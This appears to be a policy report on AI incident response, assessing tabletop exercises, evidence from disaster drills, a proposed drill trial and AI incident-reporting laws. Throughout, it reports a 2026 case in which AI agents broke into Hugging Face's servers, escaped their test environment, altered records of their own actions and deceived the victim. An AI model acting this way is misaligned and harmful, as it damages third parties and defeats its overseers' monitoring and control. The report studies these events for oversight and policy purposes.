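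National agencies also had no general assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Officials found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and they struggled to decide whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely.

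These sessions are better evidence than the Societal Warfare games of how people in government would reason, because the players were senior policymakers rather than a mixture of former officials and students. But they were playing ministers rather than doing their own jobs, and an official who argues well in that role may still not know whom to call if a crisis happens on a weekend.

RAND's accounts of both sets of games end with recommendations but don't name any government that has changed a plan as a result. Governments may have made such changes privately or may need more time. CISA's exercises have a clearer outcome, probably because CISA both organised them and wrote the document it wanted to improve.

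### Exercises since July 2026

*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 22 July, describes a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of the US Congress considered how to respond to simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only the day before the article was published, so the exercise's designers could hardly have drawn on it. In their scenario, a foreign government directed the attacks, so it was poor preparation for an incident that nobody ordered. Other governments may have held exercises since then without announcing them.

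AI companies have been preparing too, though partly for political reasons. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

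OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, and said it doesn't treat these scenarios as inevitable. Its statement includes no dates, participants or examples of changes the company made afterwards, so outsiders can't judge whether the exercises have made it better at handling an emergency. It is also unclear from the statement whether these are the discussions Curi describes. Anthropic declined to comment.

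Curi's more serious charge is that the executives know regulation has no chance of passing now and want to use this planning to shape the laws American leaders will turn to after a first disaster. The work includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI.

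There is a reasonable case for some of this, because legislators who have to act within weeks of a disaster will need technical help, and bad rules written in a panic could last for years. But the companies would be advising on limits to their own business when they might be responsible for the harm. Curi's account doesn't identify the executives or quote any draft legislation, so it is evidence of an intention but not of a finished plan.

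The two purposes also call for different exercises. A company that wants to influence Congress needs its lobbyists and lawyers to take part, while one that wants to stop a runaway agent needs its engineers. If a developer published even a short after-action report listing the changes it had completed, outsiders could see which purpose it had been practising for.

### Problems that keep coming up

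Several difficulties came up in more than one exercise, even though the scenarios and kinds of players differed. The table compares these difficulties with what happened in the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach.

| Problem | Where it came up | What happened in the real cases |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed threshold for a crisis | European sessions; the Washington simulation raised the related question of a proportionate response | OpenAI promised to define levels of severity only after the Hugging Face attack |
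| Slow attribution | Societal Warfare games; verifying intelligence was also hard in the Washington simulation | OpenAI needed four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to recognise its own agents |
| Unclear authority or missing contacts | Societal Warfare games, between federal and state officials; CISA's first exercise, which helped participants find contacts | OpenAI's warning to Australia went to a public inbox and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office |
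| Dependence on the developer's account | European sessions | OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was wrong about credentials |
| Slow cooperation between countries | European sessions and Societal Warfare games | No close parallel, since the worst delays were inside OpenAI and the Australian government |

The real cases are a useful check on the exercises because the people involved weren't following a script. Most of the exercises also took place first, so their organisers couldn't have copied the problems from the news. But the exercises deserve only limited credit for anticipating these problems, because responders to almost any emergency complain about confused authority and late information. It would be more impressive if an exercise had predicted something specific, such as a developer failing to recognise its own agents in another company's breach report.

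The scenarios also skip the detection stage. In the Societal Warfare and European exercises, players begin with a visible crisis and have to decide what it is and what to do about it. In the Medicare case, much of the trouble came earlier, because nobody knew for about 54 days that anything had happened. An exercise that opens with a Cabinet briefing can't reveal that kind of failure.

None of these organisers describes basing a scenario on a particular recorded AI incident. This made sense for RAND, which wanted to study crises far worse than any on record. CISA and the European organisers were dealing with threats closer to the present, and real incidents could now give them details that a scenario writer might not think of.

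### What agreement among players shows

RAND describes the results of its 26 games as what participants "believed would be necessary", and they should be read as beliefs. Suppose players in all 26 games had asked for faster attribution. If the games were comparable and independent of one another, a statistician could be 95% confident that players would ask for it in at least 89% of similar games, because 0.89^26 is about 5%. That would be strong evidence of what such players want, but it wouldn't show how likely the crisis is or whether faster attribution would end it.

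The results of an exercise are hard to interpret partly because its writers decide the facts of the scenario. RAND wrote a Societal Warfare campaign that mixed protest, propaganda, hacking and sabotage, and players struggled to say who was responsible. Seven groups played the scenario, so this result doesn't depend on one unusual group, but they all faced a problem that RAND had made difficult. If investigators in the scenario had quickly traced the money to Beijing, players might have worried about something else.

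Players can also share a mistaken assumption. People who work on AI policy in the same city tend to read the same reports and know the same experts, so 26 groups of them may repeat the assumption without testing it. A standard note-taking template, like the one RAND used in the Societal Warfare games, makes games easier to compare but can add to this problem, because notetakers may neglect remarks that don't fit its headings.

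Some results from these exercises are more solid than others. Observers could see European officials spend time debating whether they had a crisis. The officials also said that national agencies lacked an assessment of their exposure to AI-enabled attacks, a claim that a government can check by asking each agency for one. Their belief that agreed thresholds would speed up the response is a prediction. RAND could test it, at least within a game, by giving half of its future groups a threshold in advance and comparing how soon each group acts.

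Attribution would be a good subject for a test with real records. An organiser could give a team of analysts the victim's logs from a past incident, with the names removed, and time how long they take to trace the attack to a particular developer. Some analysts might recognise a famous case like the Hugging Face incident, so a less familiar one would work better. The organiser could also note which records the analysts asked for and couldn't get, because a real victim would have to request them from the developer.

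## Do exercises improve the response to a real emergency?

People who have just finished a tabletop exercise may feel sure that they could handle a crisis, and still send the warning to the wrong inbox when one comes. Research on exercises measures four different outcomes, and writers often present evidence of one as if it were evidence of another:

- **Confidence:** whether participants feel better prepared. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes tabletops in four countries. In two of them, the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of those who filled in the evaluation agreed that they were now better prepared for a health emergency.
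- **Knowledge:** whether participants know more, for example about their own role. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites work by Alim and colleagues, who tested participants before and after training.
- **Quality of the plan:** whether the organisation finds faults in its plan and corrects them.
- **Performance in a real event:** whether people respond faster, make better decisions or prevent more harm.

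Performance in a later exercise is a closer measure of how people would respond to a real emergency than a questionnaire is. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes how independent evaluators assessed a mass-casualty exercise at Yoseftal Hospital in Israel in October 2023. A working group then designed training around the weaknesses the evaluators had found. But an exercise is still a substitute for an emergency, and the participants usually know that nobody will die.

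Most research on exercises doesn't measure their effect on the response to a real emergency. *The impacts of disaster exercises on participants* (Peterson and Perry, 1999) observed that researchers widely assumed exercises had many benefits but that few studies confirmed this. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed the research on health exercises and found growing evidence of benefits immediately afterwards but little about the effect on real responses. *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016) found that evaluators drew their lessons mainly from observation and debriefs, and that the field lacked a comprehensive body of knowledge.

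Newer reviews haven't established whether exercises improve the response to a real emergency. *Use of simulation in full-scale exercises for response to disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) could not combine the results of full-scale exercises into one measure of effectiveness because the studies had measured such different things. The 2025 review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* screened 353 search results and another 86 studies from the 2017 review. Only 15 met its criteria, and some of those are descriptive accounts of how organisers ran their exercises.

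The accounts of AI exercises published by CISA, RAND and others don't report how participants performed in a later emergency. OpenAI took part in CISA's first exercise and sent a misdirected email to Australia two years later, but this is weak evidence that the exercise didn't help, because the people who wrote the email may not have attended. The best evidence on whether exercises improve real responses comes from hospitals.

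### Hospitals and the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Health workers in the city had rehearsed for a very similar attack two months earlier. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 fictional casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff worked in real time through a bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport with 187 simulated casualties. Both exercises tested a new plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would receive.

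*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK. Of the 86 replies, 79 were about the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

Those who had exercised felt better prepared. They rated their own training at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 in the other group, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the two groups gave almost the same ratings to their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30). About nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear. The researchers made 18 such comparisons, and only the one about personal training showed a clear difference. (They mention a four-point scale, but some averages are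 above four, so some questions must have used a longer one.)

The survey therefore shows a benefit in confidence but none in self-rated performance. The exercises may still have improved performance, because with groups this small the survey could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. The two groups also worked in the same hospitals on the same night, and one consultant said that colleagues who had skipped the exercises were glad to have him there because he knew what to do. If trained staff helped untrained staff perform well, comparing the two groups would understate the benefit.

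Interviews with 21 of the responders give more persuasive evidence because they describe particular decisions. One had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for patients with head injuries, and said this changed which patients he sent to theatre after the bombing. Others described a faster supply of blood and a one-way route for patients through the hospital. Ambulance controllers didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the plan already specified this. Managers used the unfinished plan that night because Socrates had given them confidence in it.

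Of the 20 respondents who attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, but only two of the five who attended only Elsa, the tabletop, said the same. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Elsa was designed for commanders, while most of those surveyed worked directly with patients. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about preparing technical staff through discussion alone.

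Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but "objective" is the wrong word because nearly all of the evidence is responders' self-reports from a voluntary survey months later. Three of the researchers had worked for the Public Health England department responsible for emergency response when the exercises took place, though not on the teams that delivered them. Researchers could test the effect better by using hospital records to compare how long patients waited for blood or surgery with waiting times after a similar attack elsewhere.

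The timing was also unusually favourable. Several interviewees said the exercise was fresh in their minds, and one, who had panicked for a couple of minutes before finding her instructions, doubted that she would have done as well six months later.

### Exercises that foresaw a disaster

Three other exercises each simulated an emergency similar to one that later happened. The organisers of all three learned something important, but governments or police did not fully act on it.

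| Exercise | What it exposed | The real event | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winchester Accord, May 2016 | The police officer in charge of the early response had too much to do | Manchester Arena bombing, 12 months later | Police knew of the problem but had not taken adequate steps to fix it |
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | New Orleans would struggle with evacuation, shelter, rescue and medical care | Hurricane Katrina, 13 months later | Governments had carried out only some of the lessons |
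| Cygnus, 2016 | The UK could not cope with a severe pandemic | COVID-19, at least three years later | The national pandemic strategy was the same as in 2011 |

Winchester Accord is a good comparison with Socrates because it concerned the same city and the same attack. The exercise simulated a terrorist attack at a shopping centre. The force duty officer, who takes charge in the first stage of such an attack in Greater Manchester, was overwhelmed both in the exercise and after the real bombing. The Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the chair of the public inquiry into the bombing called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". An inspector had warned an assistant chief constable about the problem in 2016. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to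 Manchester Arena bombing* lists the failure to correct it among the inquiry's main findings, and Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on lessons from exercises.

The hospitals had two months to make changes and the police had a year, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference. The kind of change may explain more of it. A hospital department can rearrange its own blood supply, but taking work away from a duty officer requires someone else who is trained and on call to do it.

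Hurricane Pam was a planning exercise about a catastrophic hurricane in south-east Louisiana. Officials wanted it to produce detailed plans to connect local and state arrangements to national ones. State officials had seen the need for such planning in 1998, after Hurricane Georges, but the first workshop did not take place until July 2004. The US *Senate Hearing 109-403* later examined what had delayed federal funding under two presidents.

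Officials had not forgotten the Hurricane Pam exercise when Katrina approached. On 27 August 2005, two days before landfall, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) warned in a briefing document that the real storm would be worse than the simulated one. But this knowledge could achieve little at that stage, as medical care shows. The exercise had shown that responders would have to move and look after thousands of medically vulnerable people, but many were still in the city when the storm arrived. About 235 people died in 28 of Louisiana's hospitals and nursing homes.

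*A Failure of Initiative*, the US House Select Committee's report on Katrina, found that every level of government had recognised the danger but that work on the lessons of the Hurricane Pam exercise was incomplete. It said that "Category 5 needs elicited a Category 1 response". The report also credited accurate weather forecasts with preventing further deaths. Officials could use the forecasts immediately, but most of Pam's lessons required vehicles, contracts and agreements that nobody could arrange in two days.

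Exercise Cygnus was a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Its final report said the UK's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic that affected every sector. Dan Peters reports in the local government magazine The MJ that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard evidence that the lessons had been kept secret from councils, which run services such as social care. Councils therefore had little chance to correct the faults the exercise had found.

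The strategy that Cygnus might have changed dated from 2011, and the government never updated it before COVID-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). The strategy's assumptions implied up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million, and it aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks. The Inquiry explains that when officials called the country well prepared, they meant that it should have been able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them. An exercise can make people better at carrying out a plan like this without anyone asking whether the plan has the right aim.

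Cygnus also shows that practice can improve a team's decisions but can't add capacity, such as hospital beds or a national system for testing and tracing. When an exercise reveals a shortage of this kind, reporting it is only useful if someone then funds the extra capacity.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings included a failure to learn fully from past exercises, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations. The inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a regular UK-wide pandemic exercise that covers several waves over a number of years. They also call on governments to publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, followed by a plan of specific steps, unless national security prevents it. In its June 2025 progress report, the UK Government (2025) marked a neighbouring recommendation as closed, but not these two.

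### What debriefs add

There is much better evidence for the discussion after an exercise than for the exercise as a whole. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled the results of earlier studies, covering 46 samples with a total of 2,136 teams and individuals. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants discussed specific events, used more than one source of information, aimed to improve rather than to judge, and worked out lessons for themselves instead of just being told by a manager what they did wrong.

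People who had debriefs outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. If teams without a debrief took an average of 60 minutes to warn a victim, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, an effect of this size would cut the average to about 50 minutes.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25% improvement, which appears to refer to a team's rank rather than its raw performance. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 puts the average debriefed team ahead of about 75% of teams that weren't debriefed, 25 percentage points more than the 50% expected if debriefs did nothing. The other percentages in their tables match the same conversion. The raw improvement in the example above was smaller, with teams becoming 17% faster.

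The measured benefit also depends on the type of measure. The effect was 1.07 in studies that relied on people's ratings of performance, but 0.58 in those that used objective measures such as simulator scores. Asking people whether an exercise went well is therefore likely to overstate its benefit. Removing three studies with extreme results reduced the overall effect from 0.67 to 0.54, which is still considerable for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

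*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) later also found a benefit, with an average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. It is less clear whether a debrief needs an outside leader. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a much larger effect with a facilitator (0.75) than without one (0.25), but very few of their samples lacked one. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 operating-room teams and found that those who ran their own debriefs improved about as much as those led by an instructor. Every team had some kind of debrief, so part of the improvement may have come from trying the task a second time.

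These studies mostly concern small teams that carry out a task, discuss it and then do something similar. Of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis, 40 came from simulations, and the average team had about five members. This is good evidence for ending a tabletop exercise with a debrief, but weaker evidence that the debrief will help in an AI crisis a year later, when the developer, the victim and the regulator may never have met and may face a problem they didn't practise.

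### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Major emergencies are rare, so it is hard to collect enough cases to test whether exercises help. Suppose one organisation in 50 has a serious incident each year. A researcher who followed 100 organisations for 10 years would expect to see about 20 incidents. If half of the organisations held exercises, the researcher would be comparing roughly 10 incidents in each group, and those incidents would differ in size, timing and luck.

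Organisations also choose whether to hold exercises. A well-run company may hold more exercises and also respond better because it has capable staff and good monitoring, so exercises would look more useful than they are. The bias can also go the other way, because a company that has just had a bad incident may start holding exercises knowing it is vulnerable, and still respond badly to the next emergency.

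Even when a researcher knows that an organisation improved, an exercise is rarely the only thing that changed. After a serious incident, a developer may run a tabletop exercise, install new monitors and hire more security staff in the same month. If it detects the next incident sooner, the detection time alone doesn't show how much the exercise contributed.

Official inquiries are also limited because governments usually set them up after something has gone badly wrong. If an exercise helps officials contain an outbreak in its first week, there may be no inquiry to record its effect. Pam and Cygnus are therefore a biased sample, and they can't show how often exercises fail to produce change. Investigators also read old exercise reports with hindsight. A report that lists 50 possible problems will probably include some that later happen, and readers remember those.

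The cases do at least show that an exercise can identify a serious weakness, in the right place and early enough to fix it, and that the weakness can still go uncorrected. Manchester's hospitals did correct the weaknesses their exercises found, if their staff's accounts can be trusted. Completing the corrective actions seems to matter at least as much as holding the exercise.

### A trial for AI teams

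AI developers could get a clearer answer than hospitals can, because their systems already record when an alert appears, who opens it and what that person does next. Since real disasters are rare, developers could study unannounced drills instead. Skryabina and colleagues cite an unannounced mass-vaccination exercise in Philadelphia as one case in which practice under pressure revealed errors that discussions and normal work had missed.

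An outside body such as AISI or METR could test whether tabletop exercises help by recruiting teams that run AI agents at several developers. It would give each team an unannounced drill to measure its starting point, then assign the teams at random to two groups. The first group would hold a two-hour tabletop with a debrief and have six weeks to carry out the corrective actions. The second would spend two hours reading and discussing the company's written response plan, and would get the tabletop after the trial. Both groups would set aside two hours to think about incidents, so that alone could not explain a better result in the first group.

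Random assignment should apply to whole teams rather than individuals, because in the Manchester hospitals staff who had practised helped colleagues who had not. Teams that share a duty engineer or a lawyer should go into the same group. Some improvements, such as a new phone number for a government agency, would still reach everyone, so the organisers should record every change a company makes during the trial.

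In each drill, organisers would insert a harmless, fictional record of an agent's activity into the logs that the team's monitors read. The record might show an agent entering a website that belongs to a partner organisation. They would then measure four times:

- **Detection:** from the moment the record appears until an alert reaches a person.
- **Recognition:** from the alert until someone decides that the activity is a real problem.
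- **Containment:** from that decision until someone with the authority to do so orders the agent to stop.
- **Notification:** from recognition until a named person at the partner organisation has received the warning and can repeat the main facts correctly.

Detection depends mostly on software, as it did in OpenAI's September escape, and a tabletop exercise can do little to speed that up. The trial should therefore judge the exercise mainly by notification time, which depends on people, and use detection time to check that the two groups had similar monitoring. Assessors who don't know which group a team belongs to should also score each warning for accuracy.

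Some teams may never notice the activity or warn anyone. Leaving them out would make their group look faster than it was, so the organisers should end each drill after a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, and count those teams as not having finished. The organisers could then compare, hour by hour, the share of teams in each group that had sent a correct warning.

Each group needs roughly 15.7/*d*² teams for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An effect of 0.67, as in the 2013 analysis of debriefs, would require about 35 teams in each group. An effect of 0.4, which seems more realistic several weeks after a single tabletop, would require 98. Adjusting for each team's performance in the first drill can reduce these numbers. If results in the first and later drills had a correlation of 0.6, the requirement of 98 teams would fall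 by 36%, to about 63.

A single developer may not have enough separate teams, so several developers would have to take part, perhaps with cloud companies and government agencies. Controlled studies of team training are possible. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) found 51 articles that tested 72 different programmes against a comparison group. It would be harder to persuade rival companies to let an outsider time their staff and publish the results, even if they showed that tabletop exercises made no difference.

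The organisers should hold one drill about six weeks after the tabletop and another after six months, since nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Both drills should use a different scenario from the tabletop. If a team practised with a transport agency's website, the drill might involve a stolen password at a hospital supplier. This would show whether the team had learned how to respond or had only remembered the answer.

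Unannounced drills could lead a team to shut down valuable work, alarm a real victim or ignore a genuine attack that it assumes is a test. One senior person at each company should therefore know about the drill and be able to end it at once. The partner organisation should agree beforehand to receive fictional warnings at any hour. Companies should tell staff that drills will happen at some point during the year, but that they must treat every alert as real until that senior person tells them otherwise.

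Even a successful trial would measure performance only in drills. To compare drills with real emergencies, each company could agree to publish the same four timings for every real incident over the next two years, and say which group the responding team had been in. There would probably be too few incidents to compare the groups reliably, but the timings would show whether those in drills were anywhere near those in real events. If a team warns its partner in 40 minutes during a drill but takes four days in a real incident, the organisers will know that the drill left out whatever caused the delay.

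## How do incident reports lead to changes in law and official guidance?

Companies would have to volunteer for a trial like that, and some may not want to publish their response times. Governments can instead require them to report incidents, and several have begun to do so. Officials who read many reports may notice a pattern, such as the same fault at three developers, and change the rules to address it. Legislators can also write a review date into a law, so that someone has to check whether it still works even when nobody is campaigning to change it. Both processes are slow, and a single prominent case can lead politicians to act before either one leads to a change.

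### What companies must report

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which companies use for sensitive purposes such as hiring. Their providers must report a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues explain is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
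- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with other countries' rules. The code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 73 doesn't list separately, and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

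California and New York regulate "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but sets a much shorter reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

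| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulators | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other periods for other harms | The duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
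| California's SB 53 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, plus the same 24-hour rule | From 1 January 2027 |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until then. The delay doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models.

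The two American deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Suppose a company suspects on 1 March that its agents broke into a bank, but doesn't confirm it until 22 March. It could argue that it has until 6 April to report in California, while its New York deadline might be 4 March.

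A reporting deadline cannot start until the company notices the incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after recognising the agents as its own, so the authorities would not have learned of it any sooner under a 72-hour rule. A short deadline would have been more useful in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before it told anyone in Australia. But the incident would have had to meet the legal definition, and an official in California or New York would then have had to pass the warning to the Australian government.

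### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Under SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident if it falls into any one of four categories.

| Category in SB 53 | How the July attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No published account of the attack mentions an injury |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | The conduct fits, but the scale of the harm does not |
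| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without any reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It lists the kinds of conduct covered, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but nothing suggests that they caused harm near that scale.

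The fourth category doesn't require harm. Agents altered records of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, and they escaped from an environment meant to contain them. SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so the exception may not apply. However, the alterations METR found were small and obvious experiments, and escaping through a software flaw isn't clearly a "deceptive technique". Much of the agents' more serious deception was also aimed at Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

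California's officials decided that the law did not require the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. That is the more natural reading of the law, but Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, including the altered transcripts. LawAI, a legal research organisation, examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear" whether they covered the attack.

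The attack fits the stated purpose of SB 53. The legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if models developed advanced capabilities that may threaten the public, and a California State Assembly analysis described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". Yet the attack, the first famous AI escape, didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Legislators had a catastrophe in mind when they set the threshold, and the law's findings cite an expert report and testimony about what AI might do, but no past incident.

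State officials might still learn about such an event from summaries required by SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The main model in the July attack was internal. But a summary depends on what the company chose to assess, and the schedule could delay news of a cyberattack by up to three months.

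In the EU, Article 73 would not have required a report even without the delay, because an unreleased research model in a test is not a high-risk system on the market. The incident does come closer to meeting the EU's definition of a serious incident than California's. Unauthorised access to 41 servers might count as serious harm to property, and the theft of personal data could breach fundamental rights. When KQED covered OpenAI's disclosure in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data about Hugging Face's customers or partners.

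The code of practice gives the strongest case for a report. A break-in on this scale fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day reporting period would end on 25 July if it began when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. But the code is written around models that companies put on the market, and about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The duty to report would therefore depend mainly on the other 5%, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

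### What happens to the reports

A regulator can only find patterns if the reports contain enough detail. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. California requires the same four items. Neither state requires the cause or the corrective actions. A developer may add information later but doesn't have to, so an official could count incidents from these reports but not tell whether they had a common cause. New York's office can fix this by issuing regulations that require more information after an incident.

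The laws also require public bodies to review what they learn:

- California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, every year from 1 January 2027.
- California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by the same date, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".
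- New York's office must produce a summary from January 2028, with any recommendations for changing the RAISE Act.

California's Department of Technology has to consider which companies and models the law should cover, but not what counts as a critical safety incident, which is the definition that matters most here. The Office of Emergency Services will know how many incidents developers reported, but the law doesn't require it to make recommendations. The office's first summary could contain no incidents, even though four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. A legislator who read only the summary might conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

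New York's broader instruction makes such a mistake easier to correct, because the office can recommend changes to any part of the law. Small numbers of reports will still be a problem, because if only one company reports an incident in a year, officials can hardly describe it in useful detail without revealing which company it was.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. This review is useful for adding a newly harmful use of AI, but less useful for an event like the July attack, in which an AI agent did something nobody had asked it to do.

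### When one case makes news

A law that follows an incident isn't necessarily a response to it. It helps to check whether lawmakers already wanted the change and whether the law addresses what went wrong.

The effort to strengthen SB 53 easily passes the second test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to tighten a law it had once opposed. Fortune (2026) notes that the request came a month after OpenAI learned of the attack. The incident had exposed a specific gap, which a state official had publicly acknowledged. OpenAI's motives are harder to establish, because it was under political pressure and a large company can bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small competitor.

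On 4 September, three legislators called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" and proposed a safety pact among the companies, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They were Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, who had sponsored their states' laws, and an Illinois representative. A pact can be ready sooner than an amendment to those laws, but no regulator could fine a company for breaking it.

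In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in the US Congress. According to ExecutiveGov, the bill would create a five-member federal body to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, without regulating. Its timing and subject both fit the July attack, since OpenAI had set the terms of the outside inquiry. The attack may explain why Markey introduced the bill in September, but the idea probably didn't come from it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) had already discussed the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents and has no regulatory powers.

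The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, followed many deepfake incidents. Richards and colleagues examined incidents recorded up to March 2025 and found that deepfake cases had created the greatest demand for action and new laws. The EU then added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, the same law that delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The ban looks more like the result of many similar cases than of one scandal, although the dates alone can't establish which cases persuaded lawmakers. Its inclusion in the Omnibus also suggests that a proposal can move faster when legislators can attach it to a law already in progress.

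### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026 containing ten practices, which National Law Review summarises. The table compares each practice with the most similar failure on record.

| Practice | Closest recorded failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Build technical controls on the assumption that agents will often find misconfigurations | OpenAI repaired its package store in July, and agents escaped through another flaw |
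| 2. Prepare the organisation, with severity scores, drills and a channel for reports from outside | OpenAI had not settled who was responsible for this kind of misbehaviour |
| 3. Monitor the model, its software and the network | OpenAI had no monitors for misbehaviour on the July test |
| 4. Test the monitors, and keep agents away from them and their logs | Agents altered records in at least 96 transcripts |
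| 5. Preserve evidence, and check key facts with people and a different family of models | METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of an attack in which that model took part |
| 6. Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel exposed credentials | After Hugging Face, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure |
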